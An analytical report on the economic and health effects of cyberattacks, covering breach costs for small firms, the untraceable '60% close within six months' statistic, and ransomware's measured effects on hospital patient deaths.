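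The gap between large and small firms is narrower for attacks that do damage. About 19% of affected businesses suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files, and the survey found no difference by firm size. If that rate applies to firms of every size, about 8% of micro firms and 13% of large firms had a harmful incident during the year.

Most breaches cost little or nothing, even for small firms. The table gives respondents' estimates of the cost of their most disruptive breach, including staff time and indirect costs.

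| Cost of the most disruptive breach | Micro and small firms | Medium and large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Median, all breaches | £0 | £30 |
| Exceeded by 5%, all breaches | £4,000 | £10,000 |
| Median, breaches with a bad outcome | £560 | £570 |
| Exceeded by 10%, breaches with a bad outcome | £10,000 | £83,600 |

The median cost of a harmful breach is almost the same in both groups, although every firm in the second group has at least 50 employees and most in the first have fewer than ten. A typical harmful breach therefore costs a smaller firm several times as much per employee. At the upper end, larger firms lose about eight times as much as smaller ones, which may still be less per employee. This upper-end comparison is weak because only 47 firms in the second group had a bad outcome.

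DSIT no longer publishes a mean cost, because a few very large answers can dominate it and might identify the firms concerned. The last published mean, in the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), was £1,600, or £3,550 excluding firms with no cost. In the new edition, the median among firms with some cost is £200. As with consumer fraud, a small number of victims bear most of the cost.

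In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, the closest equivalent to business email compromise (BEC) is fraud that follows a breach or a phishing attack. It affected 3% of businesses, or about 43,000, at a median cost of £110. A tenth of these victims put the cost at £12,000 or more, which implies about 4,300 firms, or 3 in every 1,000 businesses. But 3% of the sample is only about 63 firms, so the estimate for the worst-hit tenth depends on a handful of answers. The survey's technical report also points out that the costs are perceptions that nobody has audited.

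### Losses as a share of revenue

The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the research firm Cyentia Institute, has far more information about large losses. It uses a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and other public records. The median recorded loss was $357,000 among firms with revenue under $100 million and $2.2 million among firms with revenue above $10 billion.

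Firms at least a hundred times as large lost only about six times as much, $2.2 million compared with $357,000. The smaller loss is 0.7% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 million, while the larger is 0.01% for one that takes in $20 billion. Across the whole database, the median loss rose from 0.08% of revenue in 2008 to 0.65% in 2024. In the worst 5% of cases, losses exceeded a year's revenue. Smaller firms must account for nearly all of those cases, because even the 95th percentile loss for firms with revenue above $10 billion, $266 million, is less than 3% of their revenue.

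The next table applies the British, FBI and Cyentia figures to the ten-person firm, converting pounds at about $1.33.

| Loss | Amount | Share of $2 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Median harmful breach, micro and small British firms | about $750 | 0.04% |
| 95th percentile of the same breaches | about $19,000 | 1% |
| Mean BEC complaint to the FBI | $123,000 | 6% |
| Median loss in Cyentia's data, revenue under $100 million | $357,000 | 18% |
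| 95th percentile in the same data | $9.1 million | 455% |

Cyentia's median loss is nearly 500 times the British one. The British survey includes breaches as minor as an afternoon of lost work, whereas Cyentia's loss figures include an incident only if it became public and somebody recorded its cost. Most incidents in the database have no recorded loss. The $357,000 median also covers all firms with revenue under $100 million, and a firm with $90 million in revenue has much more to lose than a kitchen fitter.

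The $9.1 million figure is clearly wrong for a firm of ten people. A limited company can't lose more than it owns, so creditors and customers would bear the rest of any loss that large. The figure may also be too high for the firms it is meant to describe. Only 0.7% of insurance claims from firms with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million, according to NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), even though these firms had an average revenue of $108 million.

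For a ten-person firm, the British figures are the better guide to an ordinary harmful breach, but the survey included only 122 micro and small firms with a harmful breach, too few to show a severe loss that happens to one firm in a thousand. If the 10% threshold for catastrophic loss is applied to revenue, the firm would have to lose $200,000 to meet it. The British data suggest that very few firms of this size lose that much in a given year, but Cyentia's records include some losses that large.

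Comparing these losses with revenue also makes them look easier to bear than they are, because the firm has already committed most of its $2 million to wages, materials and rent. A large company that loses 6% of a year's revenue can usually borrow or delay an investment. A small one may have to ask its owner to put in savings or remortgage a house, so the owner's household bears the loss.

### Evidence from companies that sell protection

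Much of the other evidence about small firms comes from security companies and insurers, or from surveys that recruit respondents less carefully. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025), an online survey by an American non-profit that helps victims, has the most alarming figures. It reports that 81% of small businesses had a security or data breach within a year and that 62.5% of those lost more than $250,000.

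Together these figures would mean that half of all small businesses lost over $250,000 in a year. The United States has more than 30 million small businesses, counting people who work alone, as the survey does. Their losses would come to at least $3.8 trillion, or about an eighth of the country's output. That total is not credible, so the 662 respondents, whom the Identity Theft Resource Center obtained through SurveyMonkey, were evidently very different from small businesses in general.

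Nearly four in ten victims in that survey said they had raised prices to cover the cost, CFO Dive reports. The exact share is unreliable for the same reason, but some victims probably do pass on costs. A small firm will find it difficult to raise its prices, though, if its local competitors haven't been attacked and keep theirs the same.

Insurance claims are better evidence of what an incident costs because insurers check the bills. But they cover only insured firms, and insurers define "small" broadly. In NetDiligence's study, small and medium firms made 98% of the claims, but the average firm in that group had 54 times the revenue of the kitchen fitter. The large companies that made the other 2% accounted for over half of the costs, according to Carrier Management (2025). Ransomware and BEC were the two leading causes of loss in the study's newest edition, according to RSM's *The cost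 of a data breach* (2026).

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that had breaches involving at least 2,960 records. IBM sells security services and paid for the research, which the Ponemon Institute carried out. Even if its figures are accurate, the report leaves out organisations that had no breach or a very small one, so it can't show what an average firm should expect to lose.

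Vendors also apply official figures to customers the figures don't describe. *The $3 billion email problem*, a post by Dunker on an email security site, uses the FBI's $123,000 mean to warn mid-sized firms in German-speaking countries. The warning may be sensible, but the FBI's mean covers organisations of every size, as well as private house buyers.

Cyentia's study is more independent, since the US government's cybersecurity agency sponsored it, but the company that supplies its loss data serves insurers. Its loss figures also depend heavily on the source. For incidents in 2024, the median loss was $950,000 in Cyentia's main database and $28.5 million, 30 times as high, among those Cyentia found through news coverage.

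### Why defence costs small firms more

Some defence costs hardly depend on the size of the firm. Somebody has to choose a backup system, write a plan for an attack and check that both work, whether the firm employs ten people or a thousand. Other costs, such as software licences, rise with each employee. If the fixed part is F, the cost per employee is v, and the firm has n employees, then it spends

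F/n + v

on each of them. With F at $10,000 a year and v at $200, both purely illustrative, a ten-person firm spends $1,200 per employee and a thousand-person firm spends $210. Large firms actually buy more elaborate protection than this, but they would have to spend nearly six times as much for their cost per employee to match the small firm's. Defence costs are therefore regressive, like a tax that takes a larger share from those who have less.

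Many small firms respond by buying less protection, as the British survey shows.

| Share of businesses with | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training or awareness sessions in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| A continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% |
| A specific cyber insurance policy | 8% | 15% | 24% | 32% |
| An outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

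In micro firms, the person responsible for security is usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3% of respondents had an IT job. In small firms it is most often the office manager. The time this person spends on security is taken from running the business. One small health and care business told interviewers that it could not find £18,000 for new computers because of the state of the economy.

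Hiring an outside provider spreads the fixed cost over many customers, which explains why small and medium firms do it most. Large firms can employ their own specialists, while many micro firms may not be able to afford either. But a firm that depends on outside providers also depends on their security, and it has little power to negotiate with them. Only 12% of micro firms review the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large ones. Among businesses that had a breach or attack, 5% lost access to an outside service they relied on.

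The fixed-cost argument applies less well to BEC. The kitchen fitter's bookkeeper could have stopped the fraud by phoning the cabinet maker on a number she already had, which takes five minutes and costs nothing. Two-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity at login, makes a mailbox harder to hijack and often comes free with business email. Yet only 43% of micro firms require it, compared with 90% of large ones. A ten-person firm even has an advantage, since an employee who receives a strange payment request from the boss can often walk across the room and ask. To prevent this fraud, small firms mainly need someone to insist on these checks when everyone is busy.

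### Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers

At the start of September 2025, an intrusion led the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its computer systems, and its British factories stopped making cars for about five weeks. Suppliers deliver many parts only as the assembly line needs them, so their orders stopped when the line did. Some suppliers cut hours or laid off staff. The government guaranteed a loan to Jaguar Land Rover, largely out of concern for the firms that depended on the company.

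Suppose a ten-person parts maker has the same $2 million revenue as the kitchen fitter and sells half its output to the carmaker. Five weeks without those orders costs it about $96,000 in sales. If materials make up 40% of the price, it saves $38,000 on them and is left $58,000 short for wages, rent and loan payments. That is more than half a year's profit and a larger loss than the stolen $48,000. The parts maker may recover some of it if the carmaker works overtime to catch up, but it still has to pay wages in September.

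Attack statistics would normally record this as one incident at one large firm. The British survey was under way at the time, but a supplier that answered truthfully would have reported no breach, and the cost figures would have left out its lost orders. The burden on small firms is therefore higher than the survey can measure, and the gap depends on how many of them rely on a single big customer.

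The parts maker could not have prevented the loss by improving its own security or reviewing its suppliers, because the danger came from a customer. A cyber insurance policy that covers only attacks on the firm's own systems would not have paid, since nobody had broken into them.

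## Do most small businesses close after a cyberattack?

Some small firms close after a cyberattack, but the best-known figure, that 60% of them close within six months, has no known basis. American lawmakers, officials and security companies have repeated it since 2011, many of them crediting it to an organisation that denies having produced it.

### Where the figure came from

The earliest traceable version of the claim dates from 1 December 2011, when a US House subcommittee held a hearing on cyber security for small firms. That afternoon, the office of its chairwoman, Renee Ellmers, said in a press release that, according to witnesses, nearly 60% of small businesses will close within six months of an attack (*Ellmers Examines Cyber Terrorism Threats to Small Businesses*, 2011).

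The figure may come from an older claim about lost data. A list of computing statistics from BCN, a web hosting company, includes the claim that 60% of companies that lose their data will shut down within six months, along with an entry on computer viruses in 1999. According to Data Recovery Digest, the business continuity specialists Mel Gosling and Andrew Hiles investigated this claim and several like it in 2008 and found nothing to support them. The percentage and period are the same in both claims, so somebody may have replaced "lose their data" with "suffer a cyberattack", but this is a guess.

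People usually name the National Cyber Security Alliance, an American non-profit that promotes online safety, as the source of this figure. In a public statement, the Alliance describes it as a third-party statistic from 2011, and says that it can't verify the original source and that nobody should keep using the figure. The Alliance had, however, included the figure in an infographic on its website, which it has since removed.

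### How it spread

In March 2013 the subcommittee's next chairman, Chris Collins, repeated the figure at another hearing and credited it only to "a report" (Collins 2013, *Opening Statement of Chairman Chris Collins*). The press took the figure from that hearing, as in Fox Business' *Most Small Businesses Don’t Recover From Cybercrime*.

A footnote in Aguilar (2015) shows how the number gained authority. Aguilar was then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. He wrote in *The Need for Greater Focus on the Cybersecurity Challenges* that half of small businesses that suffer an attack go out of business within six months. In the footnote, he cites testimony to Congress, acknowledges that the witness gave no source, and suggests that she relied on a 2012 "study" by the Alliance, but the link he gives leads to the infographic.

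The wording also grew stronger. In 2011 and 2013, the lawmakers had said only that firms close within six months of an attack, but Aguilar wrote that they close because of it. CyberScoop's *Small business cybersecurity lagging as attacks increase* reports another witness telling Congress that the attacks force 60% of hacked firms out of business. By October 2016 the claim had reached India, where Firstpost's *60 percent of small companies cannot sustain businesses after a cyber attack* (2016) credited it to the Alliance.

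In May 2017 the journalist Joseph Marks looked for the original study behind the figure and concluded that no existing study supported it. His article, *How A Fake Cyber Statistic Raced Through Washington* (2017), reported that lawmakers had cited the figure in House and Senate bills and that senior officials had used it in testimony. Steve Chabot, chairman of the House Small Business Committee, had used it at a hearing in March (FenderBender, *US House Small Business Committee Holds Hearing on Cybersecurity*, 2017), and he used it again in July, after Marks's article appeared (Nextgov, *A Fake Cyber Stat Lives On in Congress*, 2017).

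Even people who work on cybercrime have mistakenly trusted the number. *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, from the Identity Theft Resource Center, recounts how one of the organisation's own staff took it from a US senator's press release, assuming the senator's office had checked it.

Security companies have an incentive to repeat the figure, because a frightened owner is more likely to buy protection. CTOvision found the technology company Cisco using it. IFA Magazine's *Expert debunks SMB cybersecurity myths*, an article based on advice from a security company, states the figure as fact in its opening lines. Stradling (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Neglect*, uses it to argue that owners should spend more on security. MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die* (2026) found it still on the homepages and sales pages of firms that run small businesses' computer systems.

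### Testing the figure with arithmetic

A figure without a source could still be right by luck. We can test it by working out how many firms would have to close each year if it were true.

The United States has about six million small businesses with at least one employee besides the owner, according to SC Media's *Data breaches don't doom most small businesses, researcher finds* (2026). Roughly half a million American employers close in an ordinary year for all reasons combined. The table multiplies the six million by the share of firms that suffer an attack in a year and then by 60%. The middle two rows apply the rates for British micro firms to American ones, and the last row is purely illustrative.

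| What counts as a cyberattack | Share of small firms affected in a year | Closures implied by the 60% claim | Compared with all closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach, in the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey | 81% | 2.9 million | Six times as many |
| Any breach or attack, including phishing emails | 42% | 1.5 million | Three times as many |
| A breach with a bad outcome, such as stolen money | 8% | 290,000 | More than half |
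| A severe attack that stops the firm from working | 0.5% | 18,000 | About 4% |

The claim is impossible in the first two rows. In the third, attacks would have to cause more closures than all other causes combined, which is very hard to believe.

This test can't rule out the claim in the last row, where "cyberattack" means only the rare attack that paralyses a firm, because the resulting closures would be too few to detect among all the others. But people usually quote the claim next to figures showing that attacks on small firms are extremely common. The Spokesman-Review's *4 in 5 small businesses had cyberscams last year*, for example, reports the survey behind the first row. An owner who read that survey's figure alongside the closure claim would conclude that their firm had about an even chance of closing within the next year or so.

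Adrian Sanabria, a security researcher, presented a different test at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. He used the telecoms company Verizon's count of 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and medium-sized firms worldwide in the year to October 2025. If 60% of those firms had closed, there would have been 4,291 closures. Sanabria searched for actual closures and found 35 worldwide since 2001, or between one and two a year.

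Sanabria's list is certainly incomplete. When a five-person firm shuts down, newspapers usually don't report it, and the owner may never explain why. But for the 60% claim to be right, he would have had to miss about 3,000 closures for every one he found. That ratio uses Verizon's count of breaches, and it would be higher if the count included the many breaches that Verizon and its partners never learn about. This is strong evidence against the 60% claim, but it doesn't give the true rate, because nobody knows how many closures Sanabria missed.

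### What a sound estimate would need

Measuring the real closure rate requires first defining what counts as an attack. As the table shows, a broad definition gives more than 100 times as many affected firms as a narrow one, and the closure rate would probably differ a great deal too.

The sample would also have to include firms that closed. Suppose 100 firms suffer a severe attack and 60 close. Researchers who phoned businesses a year later could reach only the other 40, so they would record no closures. To avoid this, researchers need to identify the attacked firms at the time of the attack, from insurance claims, police reports or a survey, and look them up later in a business register.

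Then they would need to know how many of these firms would have closed anyway. If one employer in twelve closes each year, about 4% close in any six months. So out of 1,000 attacked firms, around 40 would be gone within six months even if the attacks did no harm at all. The quantity of interest is the difference:

extra closures = closure rate of attacked firms − closure rate of similar firms that were not attacked.

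A comparison between attacked firms and similar firms has to match them on more than size and trade. G5 Cyber Security's *60% of Hacked Small Businesses Fail* lists poor management, too little capital and a bad location among the other reasons such firms fail. A badly managed firm may also neglect its security. It would then be more likely both to suffer an attack and to close, even if the attack did not cause the closure.

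Such a study would need about 1,900 attacked firms, and as many others for comparison, to reliably detect a rise in six-month closures from 4% to 6%. The British government's survey included only 122 micro and small firms with a harmful breach. At the 4% rate, about five of them would be expected to close within six months even without a breach.

### Surveys and insolvency records

Several surveys have asked owners about closure, but most measure how many fear it, not how many businesses closed. BetaNews' *1 in 5 SMBs could be put out of business* reports research by the security company VikingCloud in which nearly one in five small and medium-sized businesses say a successful attack would close them, and nearly a third say an attack costing less than $10,000 would. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the second covers only businesses in the first group. A US Chamber of Commerce survey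 put the share that would close at 27%, according to KnowBe4's *New Report Finds That 27% of Small Businesses Would Be Put Out*.

These answers suggest that many owners have little cash to spare, but can't show what would happen after an attack. An owner might borrow from relatives, delay the rent or find that most files are recoverable.

Bitdefender's *Data Breaches Force 10% of Small Company Victims Out of Business* reports a survey about actual outcomes, in which 25% of affected small firms had filed for bankruptcy and 10% had gone out of business. It is hard to see how a closed firm could have answered. Some owners may have closed one business and started another, or some respondents may have ticked boxes carelessly, as may also have happened in the FINRA Foundation's survey of fraud victims.

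The 25% figure looks far too high when compared with insolvency records. American businesses file roughly 25,000 bankruptcies a year. If 8% of the six million small employers have a harmful breach each year, that is 480,000 firms. If a quarter of them went bankrupt, there would be 120,000 bankruptcies, nearly five times the number from all causes. Even if every business bankruptcy followed a breach, only about 5% of the breached firms could have filed.

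The 5% ceiling covers only formal business bankruptcies. Many small firms close without going to court. Their owners pay what bills they can, end the lease and look for a job. Other owners file for personal bankruptcy, which the business figures don't include. Insolvency totals also don't record whether a cyberattack played any part, so researchers would have to read individual case files to find out.

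### Firms that did close

Sanabria's 35 cases are better evidence of how an attack can close a firm than of how often that happens. Most of the firms had fewer than ten employees, and all had fewer than 1,000. He left out companies that he thought would have closed anyway and those that recovered after filing for bankruptcy protection. Most of the 35 closed within two weeks of the breach. That may be partly because a closure is easier to connect to an attack when it happens quickly than when the firm struggles on for a year.

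Running out of cash was one of the two main causes. The invented kitchen-fitting firm has ten employees and $2 million in annual revenue. If materials make up 40% of revenue, its other costs, mostly wages and rent, come to about $21,000 a week. With $60,000 in the bank and no money coming in, it would last just under three weeks. Customers may owe it far more than $60,000, but if the intruder has encrypted its accounting records, the firm may not know whom to bill.

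The other main cause was loss of trust. Most of the firms on the list recovered their systems but still closed. In 2019, ransomware spread from a small computer services firm in Oregon to the dental practices it served. The firm couldn't cope with repairing all their systems and shut down, leaving the practices to manage alone.

In another case, a medical transcription firm had misconfigured a server, and in 2016 patients' files appeared in Google's search results. A client that provided 40% of its revenue left, the firm paid $200,000 to settle a lawsuit, and it closed. The owner was banned from running any business in New Jersey. Nobody had attacked this firm, so Sanabria's list covers closures after data breaches of any kind, and fewer than 35 of them followed an attack.

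### The British haulier KNP

The largest company on the list is KNP Logistics, a British haulage firm also known as Knights of Old. It was more than 150 years old and had about 750 employees, which would make it a large business in the British government's survey. In 2023, intruders guessed an employee's password, got into the network and demanded a ransom that KNP couldn't afford.

Sanabria gives several other reasons why KNP did not survive the attack. The company was already struggling, with no growth and little cash in reserve, so even a few days' interruption did serious damage. It also failed to recover its accounting files. A buyer might have rescued the business, but few will take on a company that can't show what it earns and owes. KNP had a million-pound cyber insurance policy, but SC Media reports that it paid out eight months after the company closed.

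The attack and a shortage of cash both contributed to KNP's collapse. The company might have kept going for years without the intrusion, but a haulier with more cash might have survived it. The late insurance payment also shows that a firm can have enough cover on paper and still fail because it can't pay wages in the meantime. SC Media reports that Sanabria's only suggestion for firms short of cash was to arrange a line of credit in advance, but the firms that most need one have the most trouble getting it.

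### How high the true rate could be

The true closure rate for harmful breaches in general is probably far below 60%. Half of those that micro and small British firms reported cost £560 or less, and very few firms would close over that. Firms that had already closed couldn't be surveyed, but an enormous number would have to be missing to bring the rate near 60%. The rate could be much higher for the rare attack that stops a firm from working for weeks, but neither the surveys nor Sanabria's list is enough to estimate it.

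If even 1% of harmful breaches closed the business, about 4,800 American employers would close this way each year. That is about 1% of all closures, too few to stand out in national statistics, but many of the owners would lose their income and any savings they had put into the firm.

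## What happens to patients when hospitals are attacked?

On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe, a general hospital in Israel. Staff could not open medical records, test results or scans, and did not know which patients were on their wards, according to *When all computers shut down*.

*Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* counted 374 ransomware attacks on American health care organisations between 2016 and 2021. Nearly three-quarters of attacks on hospitals affected patient care (*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*). Hospitals typically send ambulances elsewhere, cancel appointments and operations, and switch to paper records. Without electronic records, staff may have to remember which drugs a patient takes or is allergic to (Rural Health Research Gateway, *Ransomware Attacks on Rural Hospitals*).

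Attacks can also disrupt less obvious hospital systems. A French hospital cancelled operations because its sterilisation service tracked instruments digitally, and staff could no longer confirm which were sterile. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review that gives this example, also collected social media posts in which hospital staff described broken pagers and door locks, and the loss of networked fridges that hold blood products.

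None of this proves that attacks kill patients, because hospitals also overtreat people. One American study found that heart patients admitted during national cardiology meetings, when many senior doctors were away, received less intensive treatment but were no more likely to die. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of attacks on deaths.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

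*Hacked to Pieces?*, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, linked a database of attacks to bills sent to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. These figures come from the published abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

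McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's earlier draft covers 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals. In the first week of an attack, 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance, and outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44%. Admissions also fell, entirely because there were fewer urgent cases rather than fewer planned ones.

That last result makes deaths hard to compare. If a hospital turns away ambulances carrying its sickest patients, its death rate may fall even if its care gets worse. The researchers therefore focused on patients who had already been admitted when the attack began.

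Patients who were in hospital on the date of the attack were sicker than the average patient, because someone who stays for three weeks is more likely to be there on a given date than someone who stays for a night. Similar hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked provide a baseline for this difference. At those hospitals, patients in bed on the date of the attack had a death rate 2.8 percentage points higher than patients who had left in the previous five weeks. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 4.0 points. The difference of about 1.2 points is the estimated effect of the attack, or 1.27 points after adjustment for age, existing illnesses, type of admission and other characteristics.

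The table shows how the estimate changes depending on the comparison group and which attacks are included. I calculated the 95% intervals from the published standard errors and, for the draft, from its P value of 0.07.

| Version and comparison group | Extra deaths per 100 patients already in hospital | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published, matched hospitals in the same state | 1.27 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
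| Published, hospitals attacked at a later date | 1.40 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| Published, matched hospitals, without the two largest attacks | 1.15 | just below 0 to 2.3 |
| Earlier draft, other hospitals in the same state | 0.77 | just below 0 to 1.6 |

The average death rate in the sample was 3.7%, so the first estimate implies a rise to about 5%. That is one extra death for every 79 patients, but the interval runs from about one in 240 to one in 47. Some increase is likely, since all four estimates are of an increase. The "34–38%" in the abstract seems too precise because it is only the range between two central estimates.

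Deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital did not rise in the draft's results, which also complicates the finding. One explanation is that attacks mostly changed when or where very ill patients died, for example by keeping someone in hospital who would otherwise have gone home to die. Another is that many people die within 30 days for unrelated reasons, which makes a small increase harder to detect. The draft's results can't show which explanation is right, and the answer greatly affects the estimate of how many years of life were lost to the attacks.

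SecureWorld (2024), a trade publication, reports that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That range fits the draft's estimates if about 5,500 Medicare patients were in attacked hospitals when the attacks began. Applying the published estimates to the same number of patients gives 70 to 77 deaths, though statistical uncertainty alone widens that range to about 23 to 125. These figures exclude younger patients and people who died because an ambulance had to take them further.

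### Which patients were worst affected

Deaths rose more where the disruption was worse. McGlave and colleagues looked separately at 31 attacks in which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. These attacks added 1.3 to 1.9 deaths per 100 patients already in hospital, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for all attacks in the same draft. One would expect this pattern if the attacks caused the deaths.

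Among Black patients, the increase was about 2.2 deaths per 100, roughly two to three times the increase for all patients. This estimate is less certain because it rests on fewer people, but other research makes it more believable. *Rationing by Race* (Singh and Venkataramani, 2022) studied 107,000 admissions to a large health system and found that deaths rose among Black patients, but not white ones, as hospitals filled up. Singh and Venkataramani attribute this to discrimination in how staff ration care when resources are scarce. An attack creates the same kind of scarcity, but no study has shown that staff rationed care this way during one.

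### Neighbouring hospitals

Patients whom an attacked hospital can't treat usually go to another one nearby. McGlave and colleagues found that total emergency visits in the local area did not fall during an attack, so neighbouring hospitals must have taken in nearly all the displaced patients. Only about 4% of American hospitals were attacked during the six years studied, but about a quarter of local hospital markets were affected.

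In May 2021, ransomware hit a group of four hospitals in San Diego and disrupted them for four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened at two nearby hospitals whose own computers worked normally. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examines cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals.

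| At the two neighbouring hospitals | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Cardiac arrests outside hospital | 10 | 22 | 12 |
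| Survivors of these with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The number of strokes doubled, but the median time from arrival to a brain scan stayed at about 19 minutes, so the two hospitals seem to have protected their most urgent patients. That time doesn't include any extra minutes in the ambulance.

More worryingly, 1 of 22 cardiac arrest patients survived with good brain function during the attack, compared with 9 of 22 in the weeks before and after it. Longer ambulance journeys or overcrowding could explain the difference, but Pham and colleagues did not have complete data on journey times. The numbers are also very small, and both studies describe the same month at the same two hospitals. The attack probably did not cause many of the additional arrests, because the county's total rose only from 225 to 258, which could be chance.

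The national study found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. For the hospital nearest to the one attacked, the estimated change is almost zero, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 0.9 more, which would be an increase of nearly a quarter. The estimate for a wider region is more precise and makes an increase of more than 0.4 deaths per 100 patients unlikely. Both estimates are compatible with the San Diego results, because patients already in a ward bed do not depend on an ambulance.

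### Other evidence on mortality

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread around the world in May 2017 and infected 34 hospital trusts in England. According to Dameff and colleagues, *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* did not find a difference in deaths that week. Because a researcher stopped the worm on the day it appeared and hospitals recovered fairly quickly, this result is reassuring about short attacks but doesn't contradict the American finding about long ones.

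*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals, found that those affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. On such an index, 100 normally means as many deaths as expected. One week of disruption could raise the whole year's index by 7 points only if deaths that week ran at nearly five times the usual rate, and a rise that large would have been noticed. More likely, the affected trusts had other problems, such as too little money for both computers and care.

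Less dramatic intrusions might also harm patients. *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (2019) found that the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by 0.34 to 0.45 percentage points after a breach and stayed higher for three years. The breaches date from 2011 to 2015, when ransomware was rare. Poorly run hospitals may both lose data and give worse care, so this evidence is weaker than that from the ransomware study, which separates patients by the exact date of the attack.

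### Linking a particular death to an attack

If an attack causes one extra death among 79 patients, doctors usually cannot tell which death it was. Only a few cases have become public.

In 2019 an attack left an Alabama hospital without its computers for eight days. A lawsuit alleges that staff could not see fetal heartbeat readings that would have prompted a caesarean section, and that the baby suffered brain damage and died nine months later (*Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*). In 2020 an attack on a university hospital in Düsseldorf forced an ambulance to take a woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors concluded that they could not show the delay had caused her death.

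The evidence is stronger for a death in London. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals postponed operations, partly because they could not match donated blood to patients quickly. One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital trust said in 2025 that its safety investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Unlike the Alabama allegation, this finding came from investigators who had reviewed the patient's care, though it does not show that the patient would have lived without the delay.

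### Change Healthcare

The attack on Synnovis, a supplier, harmed hospitals whose own systems had not been broken into. In February 2024, a ransomware attack on another supplier, Change Healthcare, did similar damage to the finances of American health care. The company, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, passes bills from doctors, pharmacies and hospitals to insurers. When it shut down its systems after the attack, many providers could not send bills or receive payments for weeks.

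Suppose a practice with three doctors bills insurers $200,000 a month, spends $170,000 a month on wages, rent and supplies, and has $170,000 in the bank. If payments stop, it runs out of money after one month. After two, it is $170,000 short, although insurers owe it $400,000. On paper the practice has lost almost nothing, but it has no cash to pay its nurses. Some owners of real practices used their own savings to keep going.

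The federal agency that runs Medicare advanced $3.3 billion to providers, including $2.2 billion to hospitals. But only 11% of American hospitals applied for and received the money, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. More than 300 hospitals with similar or greater revenue losses received none, and these were more likely to be rural and independent. A small hospital may have nobody free to apply for emergency funds, which a large chain's finance department can do within days.

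### Why rural hospitals have less protection

When a rural hospital is attacked, the nearest one still working may be too far away for its patients. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* reports that the distance is four to seven times as long as for patients of attacked urban hospitals. According to the University of Minnesota, the median journey takes over 30 minutes for rural patients and under 10 for urban ones, and an extra 20 minutes can decide whether a patient survives a stroke or cardiac arrest.

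The national mortality study provides little evidence about such places. Only ten of its 148 attacked hospitals (about 7%) were Critical Access Hospitals, a federal category for small and mostly remote hospitals, compared with 28% of all the unattacked hospitals that could have served as controls. Small remote hospitals therefore seem to suffer fewer attacks, but the finding that neighbouring hospitals can absorb displaced patients comes mostly from areas with other hospitals nearby.

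Rural hospitals also have less money in reserve. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an attack costs the average hospital $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66% of its annual revenue, not counting spending on repairs and lawyers. At the same rate, a rural hospital with revenue of $30 million and a profit margin of 1% would lose about $200,000, or two-thirds of its annual profit, and a hospital already losing money would have to borrow.

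Thin reserves probably make attacks more likely to succeed, too. Hospitals often run old software that no longer receives prompt security updates, and a hospital short of cash tends to keep it longer. As with small firms, security has fixed costs, and a 25-bed hospital has few patients to spread them over. The evidence for this argument is weaker than the evidence on distance. Research on the lasting damage to rural hospitals, and to those that treat many poor patients, was only starting in July 2026 (McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

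### St Margaret's Health

St Margaret's Health ran two hospitals in Illinois, in the small towns of Spring Valley and Peru. In February 2021 ransomware hit the Spring Valley hospital, which could not bill insurers for months. St Margaret's closed the Peru hospital in January 2023 and the Spring Valley hospital that June. Its managers named the attack as one of the causes, along with the pandemic and a staff shortage.

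The closure of St Margaret's hospitals is better documented than the claim that 60% of small firms close after an attack, but the evidence does not show that the attack alone caused it. The hospitals stayed open for about two years afterwards, whereas most of the small firms on Sanabria's list closed within two weeks. St Margaret's also faced the same pressures as the many other rural American hospitals that have closed without being attacked.

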